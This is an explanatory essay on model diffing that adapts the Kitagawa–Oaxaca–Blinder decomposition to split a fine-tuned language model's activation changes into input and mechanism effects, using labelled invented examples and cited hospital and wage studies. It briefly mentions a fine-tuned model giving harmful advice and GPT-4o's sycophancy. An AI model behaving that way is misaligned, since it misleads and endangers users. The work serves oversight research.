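# Separating Input-Distribution Shift from Mechanism Change When Diffing Fine-Tuned Models

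## Fine-tuning, activations and the comparison of two models

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. In most commercial systems, developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it follows instructions or does a particular job well. Researchers often want to know what fine-tuning changed inside the model, and one way to find out is to compare the numbers that the model computes internally before and after. But a fine-tuned model writes different text from its predecessor, and a language model takes its own earlier words as input for the next ones, so its internal numbers would shift even if it processed any given text exactly as before. Labour economists face the same kind of problem when they compare the average pay of two groups of workers. The averages can differ because the workers' qualifications differ, or because employers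 pay the groups differently for the same qualifications.

### Tokens and generation

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the stored numbers, often billions, that determine how it computes) so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in web pages, books and computer code.

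*RLHF and IIA* (2023) formally defines a language model as a function π that maps each sequence x to a probability distribution π(·|x) over the next token. To generate text, the program draws a token X<sub>t+1</sub> from π(·|X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t</sub>), appends it to the sequence and repeats until the message ends.

Comparing two models is difficult because each one appends the tokens it generates to its input. With a 10-token prompt and a 200-token reply, 199 of the 209 tokens before the last one are the model's own output. A small change in the probabilities near the start of the reply can produce a different token, and every later step then has a different input.

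### Fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Fine-tuning further adjusts the model's weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples or feedback. *Post-training* usually refers to the whole series of steps that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

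*Value Drifts* (2025) describes the common order of fine-tuning stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to carry out tasks stated in ordinary language. Preference optimization then moves the model towards responses that people prefer. In proximal policy optimization, a widely used form of this second stage, a separate model trained on human preferences scores the responses, and a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the model it started as.

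The *base model* (B) is the model before the fine-tuning being studied, and the *fine-tuned model* (F) is the model after it. B is often a purely pretrained model, but it doesn't have to be. If a company trains an existing chat assistant on legal documents, B is the assistant before that training.

Fine-tuning can greatly change the text a model writes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to look for differences between the replies of paired models. In one pair, fine-tuning had made a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family give harmful and risky advice. That model also wrote much shorter responses than its base and made more factual errors.

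### Activations, layers and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in and leave the rest of it standing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this as

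h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attn<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>) + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(h′<sub>ℓ</sub>),

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the state after layer ℓ and h′<sub>ℓ</sub> is the state once the attention result has gone in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The running total that passes from layer to layer is the *residual stream*. It acts as a shared channel: early layers write to it and later layers pick up what they wrote.

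An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. It depends only on the model's weights and the text up to and including that token. Barolo gives the example of "bank", which enters the model as the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, but has two very different vectors by the end of processing. The same weights and text produce the same activations each time, apart from rounding. Randomness enters only when the program samples the next token.

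Raw activations are hard to interpret. A single entry in the vector often responds to several concepts that seem to have nothing to do with each other. One common explanation is that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have entries, so that the concepts have to share. Researchers therefore look for *directions* in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, learns a large dictionary of such directions and rewrites each activation as a sum in which only a few of them take part:

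h ≈ z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + z<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …

Here d<sub>i</sub> is a direction, z<sub>i</sub> is its strength at this token, and most of the z<sub>i</sub> are zero. Each learned direction is called a *feature* or *latent*. People name a feature after the text on which it is strong, so one that is strong on "perhaps" and "it may be that" is called a hedged-language feature.

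A feature's name is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it, and they warn that many directions from sparse autoencoders may not meet the causal condition. Researchers who compare models often use the word more loosely, for any direction in a learned dictionary. In either sense, the strength z<sub>i</sub> is one number per token, which a researcher can average over a body of text.

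### Model diffing

*Model diffing* means comparing the internals of two models to find what changed. The term comes from software, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) illustrates the appeal with a programmer who has to approve an update to a million-line program and reads only the 50 lines that changed.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of model diffing to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group under Chris Olah. evhub (2019) gave an early public description in the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post described the aim as a systematic way to say how models differ in terms of high-level concepts, and proposed that a human or automated overseer could use this to follow a model through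 training. LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits that post with introducing the phrase and the 2024 crosscoder work with popularising it. It also records a narrower sense, the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. Older methods for comparing networks mostly returned an overall score of how similar two sets of activations were, which can show that something changed but not what.

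The practical reason to diff models is that benchmarks check only for risks somebody has already thought of. A diff might reveal an unanticipated risk, and many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, do arise during fine-tuning. Anthropic suggests that comparing successive versions might have flagged the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, though nobody ran that test at the time. Diffing saves work only if fine-tuning leaves most of the model unchanged, and there is some evidence that it does. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely carried over to its fine-tuned variants.

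A *crosscoder* is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. For each token, it takes in both models' activations, computes a single shared list of feature strengths, and reconstructs each model's activation from that list using a separate set of directions for each model. Researchers count a feature as specific to one model if its direction is sizeable for that model and almost zero for the other. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each of the two specific groups contained between four and five thousand features, or about half of one percent of the total, which is consistent with fine-tuning making a small change to a mostly stable model. However, most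 of the specific features had no obvious interpretation, and a crosscoder's training objective can itself produce features that only appear to belong to one model.

### Own text and off-policy text

A model generates text by computing probabilities for the next token and then drawing one. An experimenter can skip the drawing and instead give the model a finished document, such as a newspaper article or another model's reply. The model then computes activations and probabilities at every position, just as it would for its own reply. "Reading" a text means only this computation. Any model can read any text that fits its vocabulary and maximum input length.

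*Own text*, or *on-policy text*, is text generated by the model that is reading it. *Off-policy text* is text that the model reads but did not generate. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action; the function π is a rule for choosing the next token. Whether a text is on-policy depends on which model reads it. T<sub>B</sub> denotes the base model's replies to a set of prompts, and T<sub>F</sub> denotes the fine-tuned model's replies to the same prompts. T<sub>F</sub> is own text when F reads it and off-policy text when B does.

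Such readings are routine. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, collected replies to the same 20 prompts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other instruction-tuned models, then had the Llama model and its base version each read all five sets. A comparison can also be made without generated text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the activations of models fine-tuned around a secret word with those of the original model, at tokens that occur in every conversation, such as the tag that marks the assistant's turn. The difference was often enough to recover the word before the fine-tuned model had produced any output.

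A measurement on a single model can vary widely with the input text. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. The median was 0.02 on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the text. The texts differed in authorship, subject matter and formatting, and their effects cannot be separated from these figures.

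### Why a gap between two averages is ambiguous

Suppose that a researcher has a feature for hedged language and measures each model on its own replies. Write m(model, text) for the average strength of the feature when the named model reads the named text. The made-up results are

m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) = 0.10 and m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) = 0.50.

The feature is five times as strong in the fine-tuned model. This difference could have arisen in very different ways, so it does not show that fine-tuning changed how the model computes the feature, for example by making it more sensitive to doubt. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the feature is zero on every token outside a hedged phrase and has one constant strength inside.

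| Possible history (invented) | Hedged share of T<sub>B</sub> | Hedged share of T<sub>F</sub> | Strength on a hedged token in B | Strength on a hedged token in F | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text changed | 10% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| Only the response to text changed | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| Both changed | 10% | 25% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 and 0.50 |

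In the first row, the feature responds identically to any given text in both models, but F generates more hedged sentences, which then become part of its input. In the second row, F hedges no more than B, but the feature responds five times as strongly to the same phrases.

Even in the first row, fine-tuning changed some computation, because otherwise F would write the same text as B. It did not change how the model computes this feature from a given text. The change may be in later layers, which turn the residual stream into next-token probabilities. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines a similar general hypothesis, that post-training leaves a model's internal representations largely intact and changes how the model reads them out into an answer. In the first-row case, a reviewer who took the gap of 0.40 as proof that the hedging feature had changed would be inspecting the wrong part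 of the model.

Even a million replies from each model would only make the 0.10 and 0.50 figures more precise, without ruling out any of the three rows. Giving both models the same prompts would not help either, because their replies could still differ, and the replies are most of what the models read. Shorter replies alone would also raise the average of a feature that is strong near the end of a text, with no change in how either model computes it. The researcher still needs a measurement of one model reading the other's text.

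## Splitting a difference into an input effect and a mechanism effect

The averages m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) = 0.10 and m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) = 0.50 come from different models run on different text. A crossed measurement runs one model on the other's text, so it differs from each average in only the model or only the text. We can use it to split the gap into an *input effect*, from changing the text with the model fixed, and a *mechanism effect*, from changing the model with the text fixed. Demographers and labour economists worked out the arithmetic decades ago for death rates and wages.

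### From death rates to wages

A town with many old people can have a higher death rate than a town with few, even if people of any given age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two causes in a paper called "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". Kitagawa divided each population into categories, such as age groups. Part of the difference comes from the sizes of the categories and part from the rates within them. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate the formula. If category k makes up a share p<sub>k</sub> of a population and has the rate r<sub>k</sub>, the difference between the overall rates R of populations 1 and 0 is

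R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>0</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> ½(r<sub>1k</sub> + r<sub>0k</sub>)(p<sub>1k</sub> − p<sub>0k</sub>) + Σ<sub>k</sub> ½(p<sub>1k</sub> + p<sub>0k</sub>)(r<sub>1k</sub> − r<sub>0k</sub>).

The first sum is the effect of composition and the second is the effect of the rates. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version with a separate term for the interaction between the two.

Researchers still use the three-part version. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored about 9.4 million US job postings by how much of the work generative AI could speed up. The average score fell after early 2022. For the period from the third quarter of 2023, they attribute 52% of the decline to a shift in hiring between kinds of job, 39.46% to changes in tasks within the same kind of job, and the other 8.54% to the interaction.

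The economists' version dates from 1973, when Oaxaca estimated how much discrimination women faced in the United States in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* and Alan Blinder published a very similar method. Both used linear regression, which handles characteristics such as years of experience without sorting workers into categories. Neither cited Kitagawa, whose two-part method is a special case of theirs. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods agree when the outcome is yes-or-no, every characteristic is a set of categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Since about 2020, many authors have used the name Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, but Oaxaca and Sierminska object that no single standard method of that name exists.

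### The split for a wage gap

Suppose workers in group 0 average 10 years of experience and earn $10 an hour plus $1 for each year, so their mean wage is $20. Workers in group 1 average 14 years and earn $10 plus $1.50 for each year, so their mean wage is $31. To divide the $11 gap, an economist calculates what group 1 would earn on average on group 0's pay scale, which is $10 + 14 × $1 = $24. The difference in experience therefore accounts for $4 of the gap, and the difference in pay scales accounts for the remaining $7.

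Economists call the $4 the *explained* part and the $7 the *unexplained* part. In their survey *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) prefer "composition effect" and "wage structure effect". Those names are clearer, because an explained gap may still be unfair and an unexplained one may come from a characteristic missing from the data.

The general formula needs no straight lines. Write X for a worker's characteristics, f<sub>g</sub>(X) for the average wage that group g's employers pay for those characteristics, and E<sub>g</sub> for an average over group g's workers. In this notation, the decomposition that Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, set out for any two groups becomes

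E<sub>1</sub>[f<sub>1</sub>(X)] − E<sub>0</sub>[f<sub>0</sub>(X)] = { E<sub>1</sub>[f<sub>0</sub>(X)] − E<sub>0</sub>[f<sub>0</sub>(X)] } + { E<sub>1</sub>[f<sub>1</sub>(X)] − E<sub>1</sub>[f<sub>0</sub>(X)] }.

The right-hand side adds and subtracts the same quantity, E<sub>1</sub>[f<sub>0</sub>(X)], which is the $24 in the example. The formula therefore holds whatever the pay rules look like. If they are linear, so that f<sub>g</sub>(X) = α<sub>g</sub> + X·β<sub>g</sub>, and group g has average characteristics μ<sub>g</sub>, it becomes

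(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)·β<sub>0</sub> + { (α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>0</sub>) + μ<sub>1</sub>·(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>) }.

With the numbers above, that is 4 × $1 plus 14 × $0.50. The linear form is popular because it also splits each part by characteristic, so an economist can report how much of the gap is associated with experience and how much with schooling.

### Four measurements on two models

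No published model-diffing study appears to have applied the full decomposition to language models. The translation below is a proposal, and the numbers that follow it are made up.

| Wage study | Comparison of two language models |
|---|---|
| A worker | A prompt together with a reply |
| The worker's characteristics | The text that the model reads |
| The pay rule | The map from text to activations, which the weights determine |
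| A wage | The strength of a feature |
| Mean wage of one group on another group's pay scale | m(model, text), with one model reading the other's text |

Both models should answer the same prompts. Otherwise a change in what users ask would enter the input effect alongside the change in what the models write. Let x be a prompt from the common set and y a reply to it. If model M reads and model N wrote the replies, then

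m(M, T<sub>N</sub>) = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y∼N(·|x)</sub> [ s<sub>M</sub>(x, y) ],

where s<sub>M</sub>(x, y) is the average strength of the feature over the reply's tokens when M reads the prompt followed by the reply. The average leaves out the prompt's own tokens for a reason. Both models have identical input until the reply starts, so any difference between them up to that point is a mechanism effect. Counting the prompt's tokens would dilute the input effect, and long prompts would dilute it most.

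For the hedged-language feature, suppose the four measurements are as follows.

| | Reads T<sub>B</sub> | Reads T<sub>F</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Base model B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned model F | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The two crossed measurements, 0.30 and 0.14, rule out the simplest explanations of the gap. B would average 0.50 on T<sub>F</sub>, as F does, if only the text had changed, and 0.10 if only the response to text had changed.

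The total difference is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A researcher can get from 0.10 to 0.50 by changing the text first and the model second:

- input effect: m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
- mechanism effect: m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Here B is the *reference model*, the model that stays fixed while the text changes. With F as the reference, the model changes first and the text second:

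- mechanism effect: m(F, T<sub>B</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) = 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04
- input effect: m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(F, T<sub>B</sub>) = 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36

Both splits add up to 0.40, but the mechanism effect is half of the gap in one and a tenth of it in the other. Quintero and colleagues found that in some data the choice of reference even reverses the sign of an effect.

The three-part split starts both effects from the same corner of the table, m(B, T<sub>B</sub>), and reports what is left over as an interaction:

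- input effect, with B reading: 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
- mechanism effect, on T<sub>B</sub>: 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04
- interaction: m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(F, T<sub>B</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) + m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) = 0.50 − 0.14 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.16

The interaction is the difference between the mechanism effects on the two bodies of text, 0.20 on T<sub>F</sub> and 0.04 on T<sub>B</sub>. It also equals the difference between the input effects for the two models, 0.36 for F and 0.20 for B. A two-part split includes the interaction in the mechanism effect when B is the reference and in the input effect when F is the reference. Kitagawa's two-part formula divides it equally between the two effects, which would give an input effect of 0.28 and a mechanism effect of 0.12.

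An interaction this large must have some cause in the text. One possibility is that the feature responds to both brief hedges such as "perhaps" and full caveats such as "you may want to check this with a doctor", and that fine-tuning affected the two differently.

| Kind of token | Share of T<sub>B</sub> | Share of T<sub>F</sub> | Strength in B | Strength in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a brief hedge | 6% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
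| In a full caveat | 4% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Anything else | 90% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

These figures reproduce all four measurements. For example, F reading T<sub>F</sub> gives 10% × 1 + 20% × 2 = 0.50. Fine-tuning doubled the response to caveats, which has little effect on T<sub>B</sub> because caveats are rare there. It also made the model write five times as many caveats. The interaction is the product of these two changes. An increase of 16 percentage points in caveat tokens, multiplied by 1 extra unit of strength on each, gives 0.16.

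The four averages alone could not have shown this, because many other tables of shares and strengths would produce the same averages. A mechanism effect also does not identify the layers or weights responsible. Fortin and colleagues similarly warn that wage decompositions account for a gap but may not deepen understanding of what produces it.

### Measuring what economists have to estimate

Economists have to estimate what group 1's workers would have earned on group 0's pay scale, because nobody observes it. As Quintero and colleagues describe, economists usually fit a regression that predicts group 0's wages from group 0's characteristics, then apply it to the workers in group 1 and average the predictions.

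The estimate can fail if the regression has the wrong shape, or if pay depends on something the survey missed, such as ability. Fortin and colleagues show that the overall split can still be correct when a characteristic is missing, but only if that characteristic has the same distribution in both groups among workers whose recorded characteristics match. There may also be no comparable workers in the other group. An immigrant's wage may depend on age at arrival, which has no meaning for people born in the country, and many of the computing jobs of 2000 did not exist in 1980.

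For language models, the researcher can run B over T<sub>F</sub> and record the result. This is the main difference from the wage case, and it favours the model researcher, who needs no regression that could be wrong. No characteristics are missing either, since the text and the weights fix the activation and the researcher has both. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from sampling, because any study uses a limited number of prompts and replies. This uncertainty will often be smaller for the mechanism effect than for the input effect. The mechanism effect compares the two models on the same replies, so the researcher can subtract one model's result from the other's on each reply, which cancels much of the variation between replies.

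The comparison also breaks down because a pay scale doesn't directly give workers their years of experience, whereas a model's weights determine both how it responds to text and what text it writes. So even when a gap is entirely an input effect, fine-tuning caused it, and the gap does not show that fine-tuning was harmless.

An exact measurement can still be uninformative. T<sub>F</sub> may include text that B would almost never write, and B's activations on that text may have little to do with its normal operation. This lack of overlap is a more serious problem when a researcher has no crossed measurement and has to estimate one by reweighting B's own replies.

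### Hard cases

Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that if characteristics lead to outcomes in exactly the same way in two populations, a method should attribute none of the gap in outcomes to that relationship. Here, that means a mechanism effect of zero. They show that two common machine-learning techniques for dividing the relationship into parts fail this test, even in very simple examples. The split into four measurements passes because, if B and F compute the same feature strengths from every text, m(B, T) equals m(F, T) for any T, and the mechanism effect is zero with either reference.

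Preprocessing can create a false mechanism effect if it subtracts a different baseline from each model's results. Suppose only the text changed, so both models average 0.10 on T<sub>B</sub> and 0.50 on T<sub>F</sub>. If a researcher first subtracts each model's average on its own text, B's results become 0 on T<sub>B</sub> and 0.40 on T<sub>F</sub>, and F's become −0.40 and 0. A mechanism effect of −0.40 now appears on both bodies of text, although the models respond identically. One of the failures Quintero and colleagues describe has the same cause, a baseline that differs between the populations. Subtracting the same baseline from both models' results avoids the problem.

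**A changed system prompt.** A system prompt is text containing standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message, so changing it changes the input. If a company releases the same weights with a new system prompt, the mechanism effect is zero, however differently the product behaves. If the company fine-tunes the model and rewrites the system prompt in the same update, T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub> are no longer replies to the same prompts. The researcher can fix this by collecting replies and taking all four measurements under the old system prompt, then repeating both steps under the new one. Holding the replies fixed and changing only the system prompt would isolate its direct effect on the activations.

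The same behaviour can come from an input effect or a mechanism effect. The company could instead train the model until it follows those instructions without being given them. A user might notice no difference, but the two models would now respond differently to the same text, which is a mechanism effect. This classification seems right when the question is what changed inside the model.

A chat template is the fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates the user's turns from the model's. Every example used to fine-tune F may have contained these markers, while a purely pretrained B may never have been trained on them. When both models process text in the template, F's learned response to the markers counts as a mechanism effect. This is correct, because the same tokens produce different activations in the two models, but it may hide the change that the researcher cares about. Removing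 the template for B alone would be worse, because the models would then process different text. It is better to use one format for all four measurements, then repeat them with fresh replies in another format, such as plain lines that begin "Question" and "Answer". A mechanism effect that appears in both formats probably doesn't depend on the markers. If fine-tuning added the markers to the vocabulary, B has no vector for them, and m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) is undefined until the researcher chooses a substitute.

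**A phrase that the base model never writes.** Suppose that F ends many replies with a stock phrase that B never uses, and that a feature is zero everywhere except on that phrase. Both models then average zero on T<sub>B</sub>. Suppose also that F averages 0.20 on T<sub>F</sub>. If B averages 0.20 there too, the feature already activated on the phrase before fine-tuning, and the whole gap is an input effect with either reference. If B averages zero on T<sub>F</sub>, the two-part splits contradict each other, because the gap is all mechanism effect with B as the reference and all input effect with F as the reference. The three-part split assigns the whole gap to the interaction, which is the most useful description here because fine-tuning made the model write the phrase and also made the feature activate on it, and neither change alone would have moved the average. Economists cannot observe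 what the computing jobs of 2000 would have paid in 1980, but a model researcher can measure B's response to the phrase by running B on T<sub>F</sub>.

A rotation turns every vector in a space while preserving lengths and angles. Suppose F differs from B only in that its residual stream is rotated and every weight that writes to it or reads from it is adjusted to keep the next-token probabilities exactly the same. (Whether this is possible depends on the rescaling step in the architecture.) Both models then write the same distribution of text, so the input effect is zero, apart from sampling noise. But the strength of a feature along a fixed direction can change a great deal. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), a quarter turn takes the activation (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the measured strength drops from 1 to 0.

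The definitions then give a large mechanism effect for a model that does the same computation in different coordinates, which is a weakness of measuring along a fixed direction. A mechanism effect is always defined for a particular measured quantity, and the researcher has to choose one that means the same thing in both models. Next-token probabilities qualify because the rotation doesn't change them. A feature with a separate direction for each model, as in a crosscoder, might also qualify, provided that the two directions match. Fine-tuning starts from B's weights, so a wholesale rotation seems unlikely, but smaller drifts are harder to rule out.

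### Covariate shift and concept shift

Input effect and mechanism effect resemble two existing terms in machine learning, covariate shift and concept shift. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, p(X), and *concept shift* is a change in how outcomes depend on those inputs, p(Y|X). In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the example of an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It was trained on patients in general and performs much worse on patients with heart failure. The heart-failure patients may have different diagnoses (covariate shift), or their risk of returning may differ from that of general patients with the same records (concept shift).

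Both shifts happen in the world, and the study decomposes their effect on the performance of one fixed model. In a mechanism effect, the text stays the same and the model changes. Suppose a new medical guideline changes the correct dose of a drug. A model that nobody has retrained will compute the same activations as before from the same question, so there is concept shift but no mechanism effect. If a company instead fine-tunes the model to be more cautious, its hedging feature may respond more strongly to a question whose correct answer is unchanged, which is a mechanism effect without concept shift. Relabelling the activation as the outcome Y would leave the algebra the same, but the practical advice would not carry over. Feng and colleagues note that the standard response to a large conditional shift is to collect more data from the new setting and adjust the algorithm, whereas a mechanism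 effect may need no correction.

The input effect is closer to covariate shift, but it is a single number for one measured quantity rather than a description of a whole distribution. If fine-tuning only switched a model from American to British spelling, its text would change on every page, but the input effect on a hedging feature might still be close to zero. Feng and colleagues similarly note that an algorithm's performance can stay steady through a large shift in a variable it hardly uses.

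Their decomposition separates the inputs into baseline variables W, such as a patient's age, and further variables Z, such as diagnoses, and treats a change in p(W) separately from a change in p(Z|W). For language models, W can be the prompt and Z the reply. When both models get the same prompts, the p(W) term is zero, and the input effect comes entirely from differences in how the models reply to a given prompt. A company that compares last year's chat logs with this year's would have to include the p(W) term, because its users may have started to ask different questions.

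## Why the split depends on which model is the reference

In the hedging example, the input effect is 0.20 with the base model as the reference and 0.36 with the fine-tuned model as the reference. The whole gap is 0.40, so two researchers with the same four measurements could correctly report different results, one that changed text accounts for 50% of the gap and the other that it accounts for 90%. Economists call this the *index number problem*, after price indexes, where measured inflation depends on whether the statistician prices the earlier year's shopping basket or the later year's.

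### The same differences with different weights

For one prompt x and one reply y, write

d(x, y) = s<sub>F</sub>(x, y) − s<sub>B</sub>(x, y)

for how much more strongly the feature activates in F than in B on that reply. The mechanism effect on T<sub>B</sub> is the average of d over the replies that B writes. The mechanism effect on T<sub>F</sub> is the average of the same d over the replies that F writes. The interaction is the difference between these averages, so it is zero if fine-tuning raised the feature equally on every reply, or if both models write the same text. In the hedging example, d comes entirely from full caveats, which are five times as common in T<sub>F</sub>, so the mechanism effect is five times as large there.

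The input effect is a with B as the reference and a + i with F as the reference, where i is the interaction. Switching the reference reverses the effect's sign whenever i has the opposite sign from a and a larger magnitude.

| | Reads T<sub>B</sub> | Reads T<sub>F</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Base model B | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned model F | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The gap is 0.20 and the interaction is 0.22. With B as the reference, the input effect is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 and the mechanism effect is 0.24, so the new text appears to have slightly lowered the feature, and a changed response appears to have more than made up for it. With F as the reference, the input effect is 0.30 − 0.12 = +0.18 and the mechanism effect is 0.02, so the new text appears to account for nine-tenths of the rise.

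Such numbers could easily arise. Suppose fine-tuning made the model replace brief hedges with full caveats, so that brief hedges fell from 10% of tokens to 6% and caveats rose from 2% to 24%. Suppose also that the feature has strength 1 on brief hedges in both models, but on caveats it has strength 0 in B and 1 in F. The feature's average strength in B is then lower on T<sub>F</sub> than on T<sub>B</sub>, while in F it is much higher on T<sub>F</sub>.

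Part of the disagreement in the original hedging example comes from measuring effects as differences. The two models respond fairly similarly in relative terms, since moving from T<sub>B</sub> to T<sub>F</sub> multiplies B's average by 3 and F's by about 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, the input effect is 68% of the gap with B as the reference and 79% with F, compared with 50% and 90% when effects are measured as differences. Changing the scale does not remove a reversal of sign. If B's average falls from 0.10 to 0.06 while F's rises from 0.12 to 0.30, the input effects have opposite signs on any scale that preserves the order of the averages.

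### Reversals in hospital data

In their 2026 study of reference groups, Quintero and colleagues examined why men and women in intensive care died in hospital at different rates. They used age, type of intensive-care unit, and the heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output recorded on admission. From 3,429 patients with complete records, they formed 139 overlapping subsets. Some contained patients of similar age or with similar measurements, and 100 were random samples of 50% or 30% of all the patients. For each subset, they fitted five kinds of regression model to men and women separately, then split the gap in death rates with each sex as the reference. They looked for reversals, where the explained or unexplained part of the gap changed sign with the reference.

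| Regression model | Subsets with a reversal, out of 139 | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer for tables) | 76 | 19 |

The criterion for significance is fairly weak, because only one of the two opposing estimates has to differ clearly from zero. Many of the subsets also share patients. The counts show that reversals happen in real data, but 27 out of 139 is not an estimate of how often they happen in general. Reversals also occurred in census data on the incomes of full-time US workers. Linear regression gave a reversal in 35 of 217 comparisons by sex, race or country of birth, and 11 of those were significant by the same criterion.

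One hospital subset contains 816 patients whose heart rate was moderately high, between the median and the 75th percentile. The men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With women as the reference, linear regression gives an explained part of 2.1 points, which suggests that the men arrived in worse condition. With men as the reference, the explained part is −0.7 points, which suggests that the men arrived in slightly better condition and that something else caused the gap.

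Most of the disagreement comes from age. The men in this subset were on average 3.9 years older than the women. Each extra year adds 0.0039 to the probability of death in the women's regression, so the age difference contributes about 0.015 there, but almost nothing in the men's regression. The men were also slightly warmer on admission, which is associated with a lower risk of death in the men's regression. But the estimate of −0.007 has a standard error of 0.011, so the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. The subset is therefore better evidence that the two references give estimates of different sizes than that they give estimates with opposite signs.

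### Why more data or a better model does not help

Small samples or a regression of the wrong shape can produce reversals, but reversals can also occur without either. Quintero and colleagues show this with two invented populations whose properties they know exactly. People in group H have an average body mass index of 25, and their expected blood pressure is 110.4 plus 1.0 for each unit of the index. People in group K have an average index of 27, and their expected blood pressure is 100 plus 1.4 for each unit. Average blood pressure is therefore 135.4 in H and 137.8 in K, a difference of 2.4.

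With H as the reference, the explained part is −2.0 and the unexplained part is −0.4. With K as the reference, they are −2.8 and +0.4. The groups' lines relating blood pressure to body mass cross at an index of 26, halfway between the group averages. Among people with an index of 27, blood pressure is 0.4 lower in H than in K, and among people with an index of 25 it is 0.4 higher. Which group has the higher blood pressure therefore depends on the body mass at which they are compared, and a larger sample would not change that.

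The explained parts under the two references can differ by any amount. Quintero and colleagues construct a case with a total gap of 1 in which the explained part is 51 or −49, depending on the reference. They also prove that if all combinations of suitably scaled regression coefficients were equally likely, switching the reference would change the sign of the explained part in half of them. Real coefficients are not spread so evenly, since a risk factor that raises men's mortality usually raises women's too. With linear regression, the sign changed in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets.

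More flexible regressions gave more reversals in the hospital data. They can represent more ways for the risks of men and women to differ, but they can also fit noise, and we can't tell from the counts which explains the extra reversals. Model diffing needs no regression, but the split still depends on which model is the reference. In the made-up reversal, running more prompts would make the estimates of −0.04 and +0.18 more precise but would not bring them closer together.

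### Averaging, pooling and reporting the interaction

The most common remedy is to average the two orders. This applies the Shapley value, a game theory rule that shares a joint payoff by giving each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the change of text and the change of model. The average input effect is 0.28 in the original hedging example, the same value Kitagawa's two-part formula gives, and 0.07 in the reversal example.

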